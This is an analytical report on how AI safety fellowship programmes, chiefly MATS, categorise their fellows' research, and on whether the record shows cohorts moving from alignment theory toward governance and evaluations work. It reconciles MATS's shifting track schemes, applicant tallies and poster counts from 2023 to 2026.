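# Measuring the shift of AI safety fellowship cohorts toward governance and evaluation work

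## The programmes and what each of them counts

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through a fellowship or course, a programme that gives a group of newcomers a mentor or teacher for some weeks or months and is meant to start them on a career in the field. A fellow is a person admitted to such a programme, and a cohort is the group admitted in one round.

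People use the figures these programmes publish about themselves to judge which way the field is moving, but no two programmes count quite the same thing. One common reading is that newcomers used to go into alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual study of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. On this reading, they now go into governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer AI development) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). Whether the record supports this depends on what each programme counts.

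### The programmes

MATS is a mentored research programme that began in late 2021. It had 631 alumni by August 2026, when it opened applications for its Winter 2027 round. Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, on their own research project. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and about 80% of those who apply for a six-to-twelve-month extension get one. MATS groups its mentors into broad research areas called tracks. Each track contains several streams, and each stream consists of one mentor or mentoring team and their fellows.

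The initials MATS have changed their meaning. The programme started under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and in 2022 the "MATS" in SERI MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", ML being machine learning. The name later gained an ampersand, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support*, the grant page for an award of May 2024, has "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". MATS's own site now gives "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security" but doesn't date the change. The old name is still in the description of the podcast episode BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, which MATS's co-founder Ryan Kidd dates to 30 January 2026 in *Talks & Presentations*. The new name appears in LessWrong's *MATS Program*, an index page whose text Kidd last edited on 18 March 2026. The podcast description is weaker evidence because old wording can linger. For example, the undated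 newsletter page on MATS's own site gives the old name while other pages there give the new one. So the new name was in use by 18 March 2026, and MATS probably adopted it not long before.

The loss of the word "theory" is weak evidence for the claim. The 2022 mentor list of the "Theory Scholars" already included both Vanessa Kosoy, who later advertised a MATS track in the mathematics of idealised agents, and Neel Nanda, whose fellows study how trained models work internally. The Winter 2027 round still has a Theory track, one of seven in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*.

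BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. More than 10,000 people have taken them, according to its *About us* page. Its first course, in 2022, was on AI safety, and it added governance and biosecurity in 2023. On that timeline, the governance share of its students rose from zero in 2023 because it began offering a governance course, regardless of what students had wanted before.

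The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers three-month seasonal fellowships in London. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes a programme in which each fellow spends two weeks exploring the field, settles on a topic with a supervisor and writes it up as anything from a journal article to an op-ed. Fellows can choose any topic within AI governance. GovAI's intake can therefore grow or change its mix of governance topics, but it cannot shift toward governance because all its fellows already work on it.

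The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) ran its first three-month policy fellowship in 2024 with twelve fellows. ERA's Cambridge research fellowship covers both technical and policy work and has supported more than 200 people, according to its *Alumni outcomes*. Constellation runs the Astra Fellowship. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research and has workspace in Berkeley.

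### The kinds of work

Alignment theory is easiest to recognise by its output of definitions and proofs. In one paper that MATS lists under its Summer 2024 cohort, the fellow Jack Foxabbott and three co-authors extended influence diagrams, which formally represent several agents who each make choices in view of the others, to agents who may hold different beliefs about one another. They proved that certain equilibria (stable combinations of strategies) exist in the extended framework.

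Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Another project from the same cohort studied a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which some moves cannot be undone. The researchers found that the network's internal state contained a plan, a pattern that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead and had a causal effect on them.

AI control research assumes that a model may be working against its operators and looks for safeguards that hold up anyway. A typical safeguard is a second model that monitors the first. In a February 2026 project from the LessWrong index, MATS researchers studied how a monitor's access to information affects its ability to detect sabotage.

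RE-Bench, a 2024 project whose 23 authors include the MATS fellow Jai Dhyani, consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that both AI agents and human experts attempted. The team collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the humans, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the best agent. The team built the benchmark because AI companies' safety policies treat the automation of AI research as a capability to watch for, so an evaluation can be closely tied to policy.

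Governance research concerns what governments, companies and international bodies should do. Ulysse Richard, one of the 2024 IAPS fellows, mapped which confidence-building measures states could realistically agree on to make AI development more predictable. Technical governance is engineering or scientific work that supports such agreements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for example, is about whether inspectors could use electricity consumption to limit hidden computing. Two of its authors thank MATS, under the new name, for making the project possible. They also thank Anjay Friedman, who co-leads a Winter 2027 stream that MATS lists under both Policy and Governance and Systems Security. Anyone who counts fellows by track has to decide how to classify such a stream.

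### Interest, places and placements

"Newcomers are shifting toward governance" can mean that more applicants ask for governance work, that programmes fill more of their places with it, or that more alumni take jobs in it. A placement is the job or other position an alumnus holds after the programme.

MATS's admission procedure separates interest in a track from places in it by design. Applicants first choose as many tracks as they like, and those who progress choose any number of streams within those tracks. The streams and applicants then rank each other, and a matching process produces one offer for each successful applicant. A person who chooses five tracks counts five times in a tally of applications by track, so the shares of applicants interested in each track can add up to well over 100%. Each successful applicant counts only once in a tally of places. A surge of interest in governance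 adds no governance places unless MATS also finds people to supervise them.

In an invented example, a programme has 1,000 applicants and 50 places a year, and 40 alumni of each cohort hold jobs in the field a year after finishing.

| Invented case | Applicants asking for governance | Governance places | Alumni in governance jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 300 of 1,000 | 10 of 50 | 8 of 40 |
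| Applicants change their minds | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 50 | 8 of 40 |
| The programme swaps theory mentors for governance mentors | 300 of 1,000 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 40 |
| A government opens a new AI office and recruits | 300 of 1,000 | 10 of 50 | 16 of 40 |

In the second row, interest in governance rises sharply, but the programme trains the same mix of people as before. In the third, the extra governance fellows take jobs outside governance. In the fourth, eight people who trained in something else move into governance afterwards, for reasons unrelated to admissions.

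Thomas Larsen, one of the alumni in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, is an example of the last case. He took part in 2022 and 2023 under John Wentworth and Nate Soares, continued that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. A count of places would put him in technical alignment research, and a count of jobs taken soon afterwards would put him in governance. Both counts would be correct, but they can't be added together, and the difference between them can't be treated as a trend.

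### Numbers and shares

A rise in the number of places for one kind of work is also easy to mistake for a rise in its intake share, meaning the percentage of the cohort's places that go to it. Suppose the invented programme doubles from 50 places to 100, with governance places going from 10 to 20 and alignment theory places from 10 to 15. The programme could truthfully announce record numbers in both, but governance's intake share would still be 20% and theory's would have fallen from 20% to 15%.

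The difference between headcounts and shares matters particularly for MATS because the programme has been growing. It took about 90 fellows in the summer of 2024, and in 2026 it moved to three rounds a year, adding its first autumn cohort. As the programme expands, the headcount can rise in almost any kind of work, so only the shares can show whether the mix has changed.

Pooling several programmes can change the governance share even when no programme has changed what it does. If GovAI expands faster than MATS, for example, the governance share of the two combined rises through this composition effect. The problem is extreme with BlueDot. If its 10,000 students are pooled with MATS's 631 alumni, they make up more than nine in ten of the total, so the pooled figure mostly tracks which online courses were running.

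The claim worth testing is therefore that, within programmes that offer several kinds of work, the share of places in alignment theory has fallen while the shares in governance and in evaluations have risen. This is narrower than the common reading. Governance and evaluations need separate figures, since one share could rise without the other. Both could also have risen because interpretability's share fell, for example, while theory's stayed the same. The claim would then be wrong about theory even if it were right about governance and evaluations.

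### Which figures exist

Applicant interest is the hardest of the three to find. MATS, BlueDot, GovAI, IAPS and ERA do not list applications by field on the pages where they describe themselves, so any such figure has to come from a retrospective or from something a staff member wrote.

IAPS was the most open about its places in 2024, when it gave the project of each of its twelve fellows, but one small cohort inside a policy institute can't show a trend. GovAI's places are all in governance. BlueDot gives yearly totals with no split by course, and ERA gives a total. MATS has published retrospectives on several cohorts, starting with Summer 2023, and it lists its current streams by track. The list names mentors, though, so a stream with one fellow counts the same as a stream with six. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, by Pranjal Garg, has the same limit. Garg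 collected the advertised projects and streams of MATS and three other programmes and labelled each by theme, which is a useful measure of what mentors offer but not of the places that programmes fill.

Placement data are less complete than they look. IAPS again gave each fellow's next step, but GovAI and BlueDot name well-known employers of their alumni without saying how many went to each. ERA names 27 alumni and their organisations, out of more than 200 fellows, and it chose the 27 as people actively working on risks from advanced AI. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. This figure still includes fellows who leave interpretability for governance jobs, so it could hold steady even if the focus of alumni's work changed completely.

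The claim as stated is about fellowship places. Of these programmes, only MATS both covers several kinds of work and has a published record of successive cohorts, so this report relies mostly on its figures.

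## How programmes sort research into categories

MATS has changed how it sorts research four times since the summer of 2023, so shares from different cohorts can't be compared without knowing what MATS counted in each. This is less of a problem with other programmes, since all of GovAI's fellows work on governance and BlueDot's students sort themselves by choosing a course.

### How a project becomes a number

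To measure research by category, someone has to choose the unit to count, list the categories, assign each unit to a category, and decide how to handle work that fits two.

Suppose two fellows spend ten weeks testing whether a language model can plan a cyberattack, and give one joint talk about it. Counting talks adds one to evaluations, and counting fellows adds two. Counting mentors adds one for their supervisor, under the supervisor's general research area, which might be computer security. If the programme counts applicants, both fellows are counted months earlier, under the research areas they ticked on a form before either had a project.

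Interpretability's share of a single cohort differed by eight percentage points depending on whether talks or fellows were counted. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, reported that 52% of the talks at the end of that round featured interpretability. In a comment on the same post, Kidd put 44% of the fellows in interpretability. Both figures can be right, because a talk may feature interpretability when the project is mainly about something else, and because teams differ in size.

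For Winter 2024-25, MATS published counts of mentor applicants, accepted mentors and fellows for each research area. Governance researchers were 17% of mentor applicants (15 people) and 16% of accepted mentors (6 of 38), but only 10% of fellows (8 of 77) worked under them. Governance mentors took about 1.3 fellows each, compared with 2 across the whole round. Only the 10% figure measures the share of fellows, and using the share of accepted mentors in its place would overstate governance by more than half.

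### MATS's schemes since 2023

The table sets out the schemes of five rounds.

| Round | Unit | Categories | Who assigns them | Work that fits two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final project | Topics, with "evals/demos" as one group | MATS | Counts under each topic |
| Winter 2023-24 | Symposium talk | Topics, which MATS also grouped more coarsely | MATS | No stated rule |
| Winter 2024-25 | Mentor, with fellows taking their mentor's track | Oversight & control; evaluations; interpretability; governance & strategy; agency | MATS | One track per mentor |
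| Summer 2026 | Applicant | Empirical; Policy & Strategy; Technical Governance; Theory; Compute Infrastructure | The applicant | Counts under every track ticked |
| Autumn 2026 | Applicant or stream | Empirical; Theory; Strategy & Forecasting; Policy & Governance; Systems Security; Biosecurity; Founding & Field-Building | Applicants for themselves, MATS for streams | Applicants may pick any number of tracks |

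MATS's old cohort pages don't show when it adopted each set of categories, because MATS reuses text across them. The Summer 2025 page now lists the seven current tracks, including Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building, which MATS added for autumn 2026.

The two rounds from 2023 to early 2024 are the easiest to compare, since fellows presented their final projects at the symposium. The categories cover projects and talks, which are close to the research itself, rather than fellows. In Summer 2023, some fellows' work did not appear at the symposium, and some projects fell under several topics, so the shares could add up to more than 100%. The "evals/demos" group also combined evaluations with demonstrations, which researchers stage to show an audience that a model can do something alarming.

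Kidd counted the Winter 2023-24 fellows in five groups, including agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised agents) at 8% and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) at 3%. The five groups add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% probably includes cooperative AI (the study of how several agents can reach good joint outcomes), which was one of that cohort's research agendas.

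In Winter 2024-25, MATS switched from classifying what fellows produced to classifying their mentors by track. It called the tracks "coarse-grained" and warned that they might not represent each mentor's research perfectly. A fellow who wrote a policy paper under an evaluations mentor counted as an evaluations fellow.

The track closest to alignment theory was "agency", which MATS defined as modelling optimal agents, their interactions and how some can be aligned with others. In practice it covered agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory. Agent foundations is alignment theory on any definition. Cooperative AI concerns how agents get along, not whether one of them pursues its makers' goals, so it often doesn't count as alignment theory. Value learning is about systems that infer what people want, and shard theory is the hypothesis that training gives a model many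 context-dependent drives instead of one goal. Researchers can work on either of these last two with experiments as well as proofs.

MATS also had twelve outside advisers rate the people who applied to mentor that round. Three of the advisers worked on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment, but only one on agent foundations. If the fellows divided in roughly the same way, most of those in the track did not work on agent foundations. Agent foundations had 8% of fellows in Winter 2023-24 and the wider agency category had 13% a year later, which looks like growth in theory but may only reflect the broader definition.

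That season, MATS also sorted research into empirical and theoretical, which would have suited the question better. It called the labels "somewhat subjective" and left some mentors in neither category.

For Summer 2026, MATS moved evaluations, interpretability and control from separate application tracks into the Empirical track. A reader of the track list alone might wrongly think that MATS had given up evaluations.

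The best evidence is an analysis of fellow selection dated 10 May (MATS, 2026). One part of it, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, sorted 34 streams open to Empirical applicants into clusters. Eleven went under dangerous-capability evaluations, thirteen under AI control and oversight, eight under interpretability, two under security and one under miscellaneous. These add up to 35 because the Shard stream counted under both interpretability and control.

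Three of the eleven evaluation streams were borderline. One worked on biological risk, security and safeguards, and was counted as evaluation because biological risk seemed close to capability testing. Another combined capability evaluations with control and monitoring, and was counted as evaluation because its description listed evaluations first. The number of evaluation streams is therefore between eight and eleven. The interpretability count is too low because it omits Neel Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately. All of these are counts of streams, not fellows.

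The Shard stream is another sign that MATS changed what it counts as theory. In Winter 2024-25 MATS counted shard theory under agency, but in 2026 a stream with the same name was open to Empirical applicants. If that stream continues the earlier research, some fellows are no longer counted under theory even though the subject hasn't changed.

MATS's analysis lists one track as "Compute Infrastructure", while an advertisement for the round, *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, lists it as "compute governance". The first name suggests engineering, and the second suggests policy on the chips and data centres that AI needs. Six of the 126 people offered places selected this track, so whether it is classified as governance could change the governance share by a few percentage points.

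The autumn 2026 list of seven MATS tracks no longer has a separate Technical Governance track, so it doesn't distinguish fellows who design inspection methods from those who compare regulations. Strategy also moved from the policy track to a track with forecasting. The MATS page for Strategy & Forecasting includes a stream whose mentors offer projects "in AI forecasting and governance", so counting only Policy & Governance would miss governance fellows.

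Technical research can also be miscounted as governance work. An earlier version of the MATS Policy & Governance page included Peter Henderson's stream on safe, aligned AI agents, which had projects on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that may outperform them). Such a stream would have fitted the Winter 2024-25 category of oversight and control at least as well.

The two new tracks also lower the shares of the old ones, even if the old ones lose no places.

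### One applicant, several tracks

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants in Summer 2026. Applicants could choose more than one of the five tracks, and the track totals add up to 3,465, or about 1.6 tracks per person. Theory drew 687 people, which is 31% of applicants but 20% of track selections. Neither percentage is the share whose first choice was theory, because the form did not ask applicants to rank their choices.

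Offers also appear in more than one track row. MATS made 126 offers, but the rows add up to 186 because some people ticked several tracks. Thirty-six people who had ticked Theory received offers, but not necessarily for theory places. For example, someone who ticked both Empirical and Theory and then joined an interpretability stream appears in both rows.

For governance, the overlap can be narrowed down. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives 445 applicants for Policy & Strategy, 373 for Technical Governance, and 584 for the two combined, so 234 people ticked both. (Its introduction puts Technical Governance at about 250, but its own tables and the funnel analysis agree on 373.)

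Seventeen people with a Policy & Strategy tick and 20 with a Technical Governance tick received offers, which gives 37 if added together. The number of actual people follows from an earlier step, in which the streams ranked the applicants they wanted:

- Streams ranked 30 people who had ticked Policy & Strategy and 25 who had ticked Technical Governance, but only 39 different people. Sixteen of them had therefore ticked both, and nine had ticked Technical Governance without Policy & Strategy.
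- Everyone with an offer came from the ranked group. At most nine of the 20 Technical Governance offers went to people who had not also ticked Policy & Strategy, so at least eleven went to people who had ticked both. At most sixteen did.
- Subtracting those eleven to sixteen duplicates from 37 leaves between 21 and 26 people.

The corrected figure is 17% to 21% of all offers, compared with 29% for the simple sum. Even the corrected figure counts people who showed an interest in governance and won a place anywhere in MATS, some of whom may have gone to Empirical streams.

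### Three hard cases

A fellow might demonstrate a dangerous capability to policymakers, for example by showing that a public model can carry out a convincing phishing campaign. In 2023 and early 2024, MATS categorised this work as "evals/demos". Rocket and colleagues mentioned such demonstrations as work for a policymaking audience, but in the same passage described MATS's research as technical "to the exclusion of governance". Kidd, defending MATS against the charge that it neglected governance, listed capability evaluations and demonstrations among the research that had contributed to it indirectly. MATS's statistics therefore classed as technical the same kind of work that Kidd cited as a contribution to governance.

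How MATS would categorise a project on evaluating dangerous capabilities depends on the cohort. In Winter 2024-25, the project would have counted as evaluations if the mentor was an evaluations researcher and as governance if the mentor was a policy researcher. In Summer 2026, its category depended on what the fellow had selected, most likely Empirical and possibly Technical Governance as well. In autumn 2026, it could belong to Empirical or to Policy & Governance, where MATS lists a stream on evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities. If the danger were biological, the project could also belong to the new Biosecurity track.

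Research on verifying compute use, such as the study of whether inspectors could use electricity consumption to limit hidden computing, fits none of the five groups in Kidd's count for Winter 2023-24. "Formal verification" is about proofs, and the mentor of the current stream on AI verification warns applicants that he means something much broader. In Winter 2024-25 the work would have come under governance and strategy. For Summer 2026 the obvious track is Technical Governance, though an applicant interested in chips might also have ticked Compute Infrastructure and been counted twice in the table. In autumn 2026 the work comes under Policy & Governance, unless the mentor lists the stream under Systems Security.

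Computing budgets may soon influence which track a mentor chooses. For Winter 2027, MATS offers fellows up to $16,000 a month of computing on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on non-technical ones. If Policy & Governance counts as non-technical, a mentor whose verification research needs large experiments has a reason to list it under a technical track.

A safety-case template is a reusable outline for a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It doesn't fit the Summer 2023 topics that MATS named in its summary, "evals/demos" and mechanistic interpretability (the detailed study of a network's inner workings). In Winter 2023-24, it would fit oversight and control if the argument rests on monitoring the model, or "evals/demos" if it rests on tests. In Winter 2024-25, it could fit the control, evaluations or governance track, depending on what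 the mentor studies. An applicant planning such a project in 2026 could reasonably tick Technical Governance and Empirical in the summer, or Policy & Governance and Empirical in the autumn.

A consistent count needs a rule that doesn't depend on who the mentor was. One workable rule is to sort projects by what they produce. A test or demonstration of a model counts as evaluations, whoever the audience is, and a tool for writing, applying or checking rules counts as governance. The phishing demonstration then goes to evaluations, while the verification method and the template go to governance. The template's category is the least certain of the three, since a fellow might spend most of the project running the tests that fill it in. Sorting by audience instead would move the phishing demonstration to governance, along with many other evaluations.

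### The crosswalk

The crosswalk matches each scheme's categories to alignment theory, interpretability, evaluations and governance. "Loose" means the nearest category includes much other work or leaves out some relevant work. "No match" means the scheme's categories give no usable figure. Winter 2023-24 has two rows because Kidd's count of fellows used different groups from the headline count of talks.

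| Scheme | Alignment theory | Interpretability | Evaluations | Governance | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, projects | **No match** | Loose: mechanistic interpretability only | Evals/demos | **No match** | All other topics |
| Winter 2023-24, talks | **No match** | Interpretability | **No match** | **No match** | All other topics |
| Winter 2023-24, fellows | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Evals/demos | **No match** | Oversight/control; formal verification; the unnamed tenth |
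| Winter 2024-25, mentors' tracks | Loose: agency | Interpretability | Evaluations | Governance & strategy | Oversight & control |
| Summer 2026, applicants' ticks | Loose: Theory | **No match**: inside Empirical | **No match**: inside Empirical | Loose: Policy & Strategy plus Technical Governance, counting each person once | Rest of Empirical; Compute Infrastructure |
| Autumn 2026, tracks | Loose: Theory | **No match**: inside Empirical | **No match**: mostly inside Empirical, partly in Policy & Governance | Loose: Policy & Governance plus Strategy & Forecasting | Rest of Empirical; Systems Security; Biosecurity; Founding & Field-Building |

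The theory category is loosely defined in 2026, partly because its boundary with interpretability is unclear. For autumn 2026, MATS lists a stream at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, for fellows with strong mathematics to do theoretical work on explaining mechanistically how neural networks behave. This work could count as theory because of its method or as interpretability because of its aim.

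The last column is too large to leave out because oversight and control, which fits none of the four common categories, was the biggest track of Winter 2024-25, with 24 of the 77 fellows.

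## What MATS cohorts worked on, 2021 to 2026

MATS ran ten rounds between the winter of 2021-22 and the summer of 2026, and an eleventh started on 28 September 2026. Four of the eleven have figures on what the fellows worked on. Summer 2024 has only a plan, and Summer 2026 has only a count of offers. The other five have no public breakdown by subject.

| Round | Fellows | What the shares count | Theory | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight & control | Governance |
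|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021-22 to Winter 2022-23 (three rounds) | Uncertain | No figures | – | – | – | – | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | Final projects, some under several topics | – | 20%, mechanistic only | 33%, with demonstrations | – | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | Fellows | 8%, agent foundations | 44% | 18%, with demonstrations | 17% | None named |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | Planned share of fellows' research | – | 35% | 17%, with demonstrations | 27% | – |
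| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | Fellows, by mentor's track | 13%, agency | 23% | 22% | 31% | 10% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | The 88 fellows named on posters | 10%, agency | 18% | 19% | 34% | 9% |
| Winter 2025-26 | 87 | No figures | – | – | – | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 126 offers | People with offers, by tracks ticked | At most 29% | – | – | – | At most 21% |
| Autumn 2026 | Not public | No figures | – | – | – | – | – |

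The rows through Winter 2024-25 use figures from MATS or its staff. The Summer 2025 shares come from counting the names in MATS's list of posters, and the Summer 2026 row relies on a much less official source.

### The rounds before Summer 2023

Newcomers can only have moved away from alignment theory if many of them once worked on it. Theory is a minority in every round that has a figure for it, so if many newcomers did work on it, that was most likely in the first three rounds.

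MATS's retrospectives begin with the Summer 2023 cohort, and even the size of the earlier rounds is uncertain. MATS took about 475 fellows from Summer 2023 to Winter 2025-26, which leaves roughly 160 of its 631 alumni for the first three rounds, or far fewer if the 631 already include the Summer 2026 fellows.

Mentor lists are the next best evidence. Ten of the fifteen mentors of Summer 2023 had also mentored in Winter 2022-23. Of these ten, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey worked on interpretability. According to Kidd, Owain Evans and Evan Hubinger supervised evaluations. John Wentworth and Vivek Hebbar worked on agent foundations or something close to it, Alex Turner on shard theory, and Jesse Clifton on cooperation between AI systems. Dan Hendrycks and Victoria Krakovna don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

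Two of the ten count as theory if the term covers only agent foundations, and four do if it covers the wider "agency" category that MATS adopted two years later. No other group had as many as four, so theory in the wider sense may well have been the largest group in Winter 2022-23, though nothing suggests that it had a majority.

Even this is uncertain, because the ten include only mentors who came back, not theorists who mentored in 2022 and then stopped. Vanessa Kosoy, for instance, was on the 2022 list, missed Summer 2023 and returned the following winter. The lists also omit how many fellows each mentor had, which can change the shares a great deal.

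Governance was almost absent. MATS backed two governance researchers as mentors in Winter 2022-23, but neither took any fellows beyond the introductory training phase.

### Summer 2023 to Summer 2024

MATS had 461 applicants for its Summer 2023 cohort. It admitted 69 to the training phase, and 60 went on to do research, 10 of them remotely. MATS reported that a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

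These two shares leave at least 47% of projects unaccounted for, and more if some projects fell under both headings. The mentor list makes it unlikely that theory was as large as evaluations, though the shares alone would allow it. If none of the five new mentors counts as a theorist, two of the fifteen mentors were theorists by the strict definition and four by the loose one.

The next round, Winter 2023-24, is much better documented. Of 429 applicants, 63 became fellows. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 20 mentors, although the retrospective on the round lists 23. *Winter 2024* gives the research areas as mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and control, and doesn't mention governance.

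Each project had a ten-minute talk at the two-day symposium that closed the round, and the organisers gave all of the first day to interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the talks. Rocket and colleagues gave a figure of 52% for interpretability as a whole, so the remaining 15 points came from other ways of studying a model's internals.

Kidd's count of fellows is a better guide to how places were divided among research areas. He put 18% of a cohort of 63 in evaluations and demonstrations and 17% in oversight and control, or about 11 people each. His other groups come to about 28 people in interpretability, five in agent foundations and two in formal verification. About six people were in none of these groups.

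Even if formal verification counted as theory and all six remaining fellows were theorists, theory would have had 13 fellows, or 21%, which is less than half of interpretability's share. Interpretability was the largest group in that cohort under any reasonable classification.

Evaluations appear to fall by almost half between the two rounds, from a third of projects to 18% of fellows. Much of that fall may come from the change in counting, since a project could count under several topics but a fellow counted only once. Mechanistic interpretability rose from a fifth of projects to 37% of talks. This comparison is fairer because the projects and talks both come from a closing symposium where one piece of work could have several topics.

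Before the Summer 2024 round began, Kidd announced the intended mix of the fellows' research, with 35% on interpretability, 27% on oversight and control, and 17% on evaluations and demonstrations. MATS had already decided that mechanistic interpretability took up too much of the programme. One reader of the retrospective counted the mentors then on MATS's website and found 11 of 39 (28%) working on mechanistic interpretability, down from about 8 of 23 (35%) the winter before. That fall is in line with the plan, but there is no public tally of what the fellows went on to do.

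The planned shares add up to 79%, leaving about a fifth of the round for theory, governance and everything else. MATS says that "at least four" of the 40 mentors worked on governance. There were about nine governance fellows (10% of the cohort) if these mentors took as many fellows as the average mentor, or about five (6%) if they took an average of 1.3, as governance mentors did the following winter. Summer 2024 is the first MATS cohort for which the number of governance fellows can be estimated.

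### Winter 2024-25 and Summer 2025

MATS has published a complete breakdown of fellows by research area for only one round, Winter 2024-25. It planned for 80 fellows and admitted 77. It put 24 under oversight and control, 18 under interpretability, 17 under evaluations, 10 under agency and 8 under governance.

The number of fellows working on interpretability fell by about ten in a year, although the cohort grew by 14. The number working on oversight and control more than doubled, from about 11 to 24. Evaluations grew from 11 fellows to 17, but its share of the cohort rose by only four percentage points.

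For Summer 2025, MATS (2025) listed 98 fellows and 57 mentors and sorted the research posters by track. There were 71 posters: 21 under oversight and control, 14 under evaluations, 11 under interpretability, 9 under agency, 8 under governance and strategy, and 8 under security. Because some posters had two or three presenters, a count of people gives a somewhat different mix:

| Track, Summer 2025 | Posters | Share of posters | Named fellows | Share of named fellows |
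|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight & control | 21 | 30% | 30 | 34% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 20% | 17 | 19% |
| Interpretability | 11 | 15% | 16 | 18% |
| Agency | 9 | 13% | 9 | 10% |
| Governance & strategy | 8 | 11% | 8 | 9% |
| Security | 8 | 11% | 8 | 9% |
| Total | 71 | 100% | 88 | 100% |

The count of people is the one to compare with the previous winter, when MATS also counted people. It omits ten of the 98 fellows, whose names are not on any poster in the list, although MATS says that every fellow contributed to the session. If all ten had worked on governance, which is very unlikely, its share would have been 18%. If their topics were distributed like everyone else's, the share stays at 9%.

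The two rounds are not fully comparable. In Winter 2024-25, fellows were listed under their mentor's track, but in Summer 2025 each project had its own track. One mentor had posters under evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control. The Summer 2025 labels are therefore closer to what fellows worked on.

Security was also a new heading, although MATS describes the round as using its "established five-track structure". Some Security projects would have had to go under a different heading a season earlier. One was about how an AI developer could prove to outsiders that it complies with laws and international agreements, which is technical governance.

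Governance made up between 7% and 14% of the posters, depending on how broadly it is defined, when they are sorted by what they produced instead of by MATS's labels. Of the eight governance and strategy posters, five were about rules, treaties or ways to verify them. The other three were about how the future might go. Two of these were alternative endings to a published scenario about AI development, and one set out routes by which people might permanently lose power. Adding the compliance project from the security track to the five gives six. The widest reasonable count is ten, which includes all eight, the compliance project, and another security project on technical standards for protecting AI developers from state attackers.

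The agency track shrinks more when sorted this way. Going by their abstracts, five of its nine posters were mathematical and the other four tested language models, for example by having them negotiate with weaker models. One of the mathematical posters was about why neural networks generalise, not about an AI system's goals. Theory in the strict sense therefore made up four or five of the 71 posters, or 6% to 7%. In Winter 2023-24, 8% of fellows worked on agent foundations, so theory's share was already low and probably changed little over those eighteen months.

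Evaluations is the hardest track in this list to define. A study of whether AI agents could make money by exploiting flaws in blockchain programs appeared under security, although it tests a dangerous capability. A project on training models to write safer code appeared under evaluations, although it produced a training method. Moving a few such projects into or out of evaluations would change the track's share by several percentage points, as much as any change since early 2024.

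The Winter 2025-26 cohort had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors (MATS, 2026). No breakdown by track is public, though anyone could make one from the online poster gallery. Without one, there is a one-year gap between the Summer 2025 figures and the next ones.

### Summer 2026 and an unofficial analysis

The Summer 2026 figures come from an analysis of MATS fellow selection whose authorship is unconfirmed. It is on a general-purpose hosting service, not MATS's own website, and its front page gives a generation date of 10 May 2026 but no author or organisation. Attributing it to MATS is an inference from its contents, which draw on application records, mentor evaluations and an alumni survey. Outsiders would not normally have these, so the writer probably had access to MATS's files. A stray "Saved to project memory" remark suggests that the writer used an AI assistant.

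The commentary in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) is unreliable. According to the commentary, the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree grew, but in the table it falls from 44% for Summer 2024 to 35% for Summer 2026. The commentary also describes a modest decline in the doctoral share, which in the table rises from 20% to 28% and then drops to 8%. Even that drop is doubtful, because the Summer 2026 column adds up to 75% and the earlier ones to about 100%, so education data are probably missing for about a quarter of the Summer 2026 applicants.

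There are similar mistakes elsewhere. According to the commentary on the admissions funnel, applicants who ticked Theory or Compute Infrastructure passed most stages at higher rates than those who ticked Empirical, but in the table, Theory applicants did better at only one of the four stages and Compute Infrastructure applicants at none. According to the commentary on what each kind of stream looked for, mathematical skill counted strongly against applicants to control streams, but in the table it counted slightly in their favour.

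The tables are more reliable than the commentary. The 126 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants add up to the 189 people whom streams ranked. Removing the seven duplicates, which the front page reports separately, from the 2,210 completed applications leaves 2,203 people. The five tracks match those MATS advertised for the round, except that the computing track has a different name. These checks are enough to justify using the tables as unofficial figures, but the commentary is not reliable enough to use.

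MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) breaks down the funnel by the tracks that applicants ticked.

| Track ticked | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |
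| Everyone, counted once | 2,203 | 189 | 126 | 5.7 |

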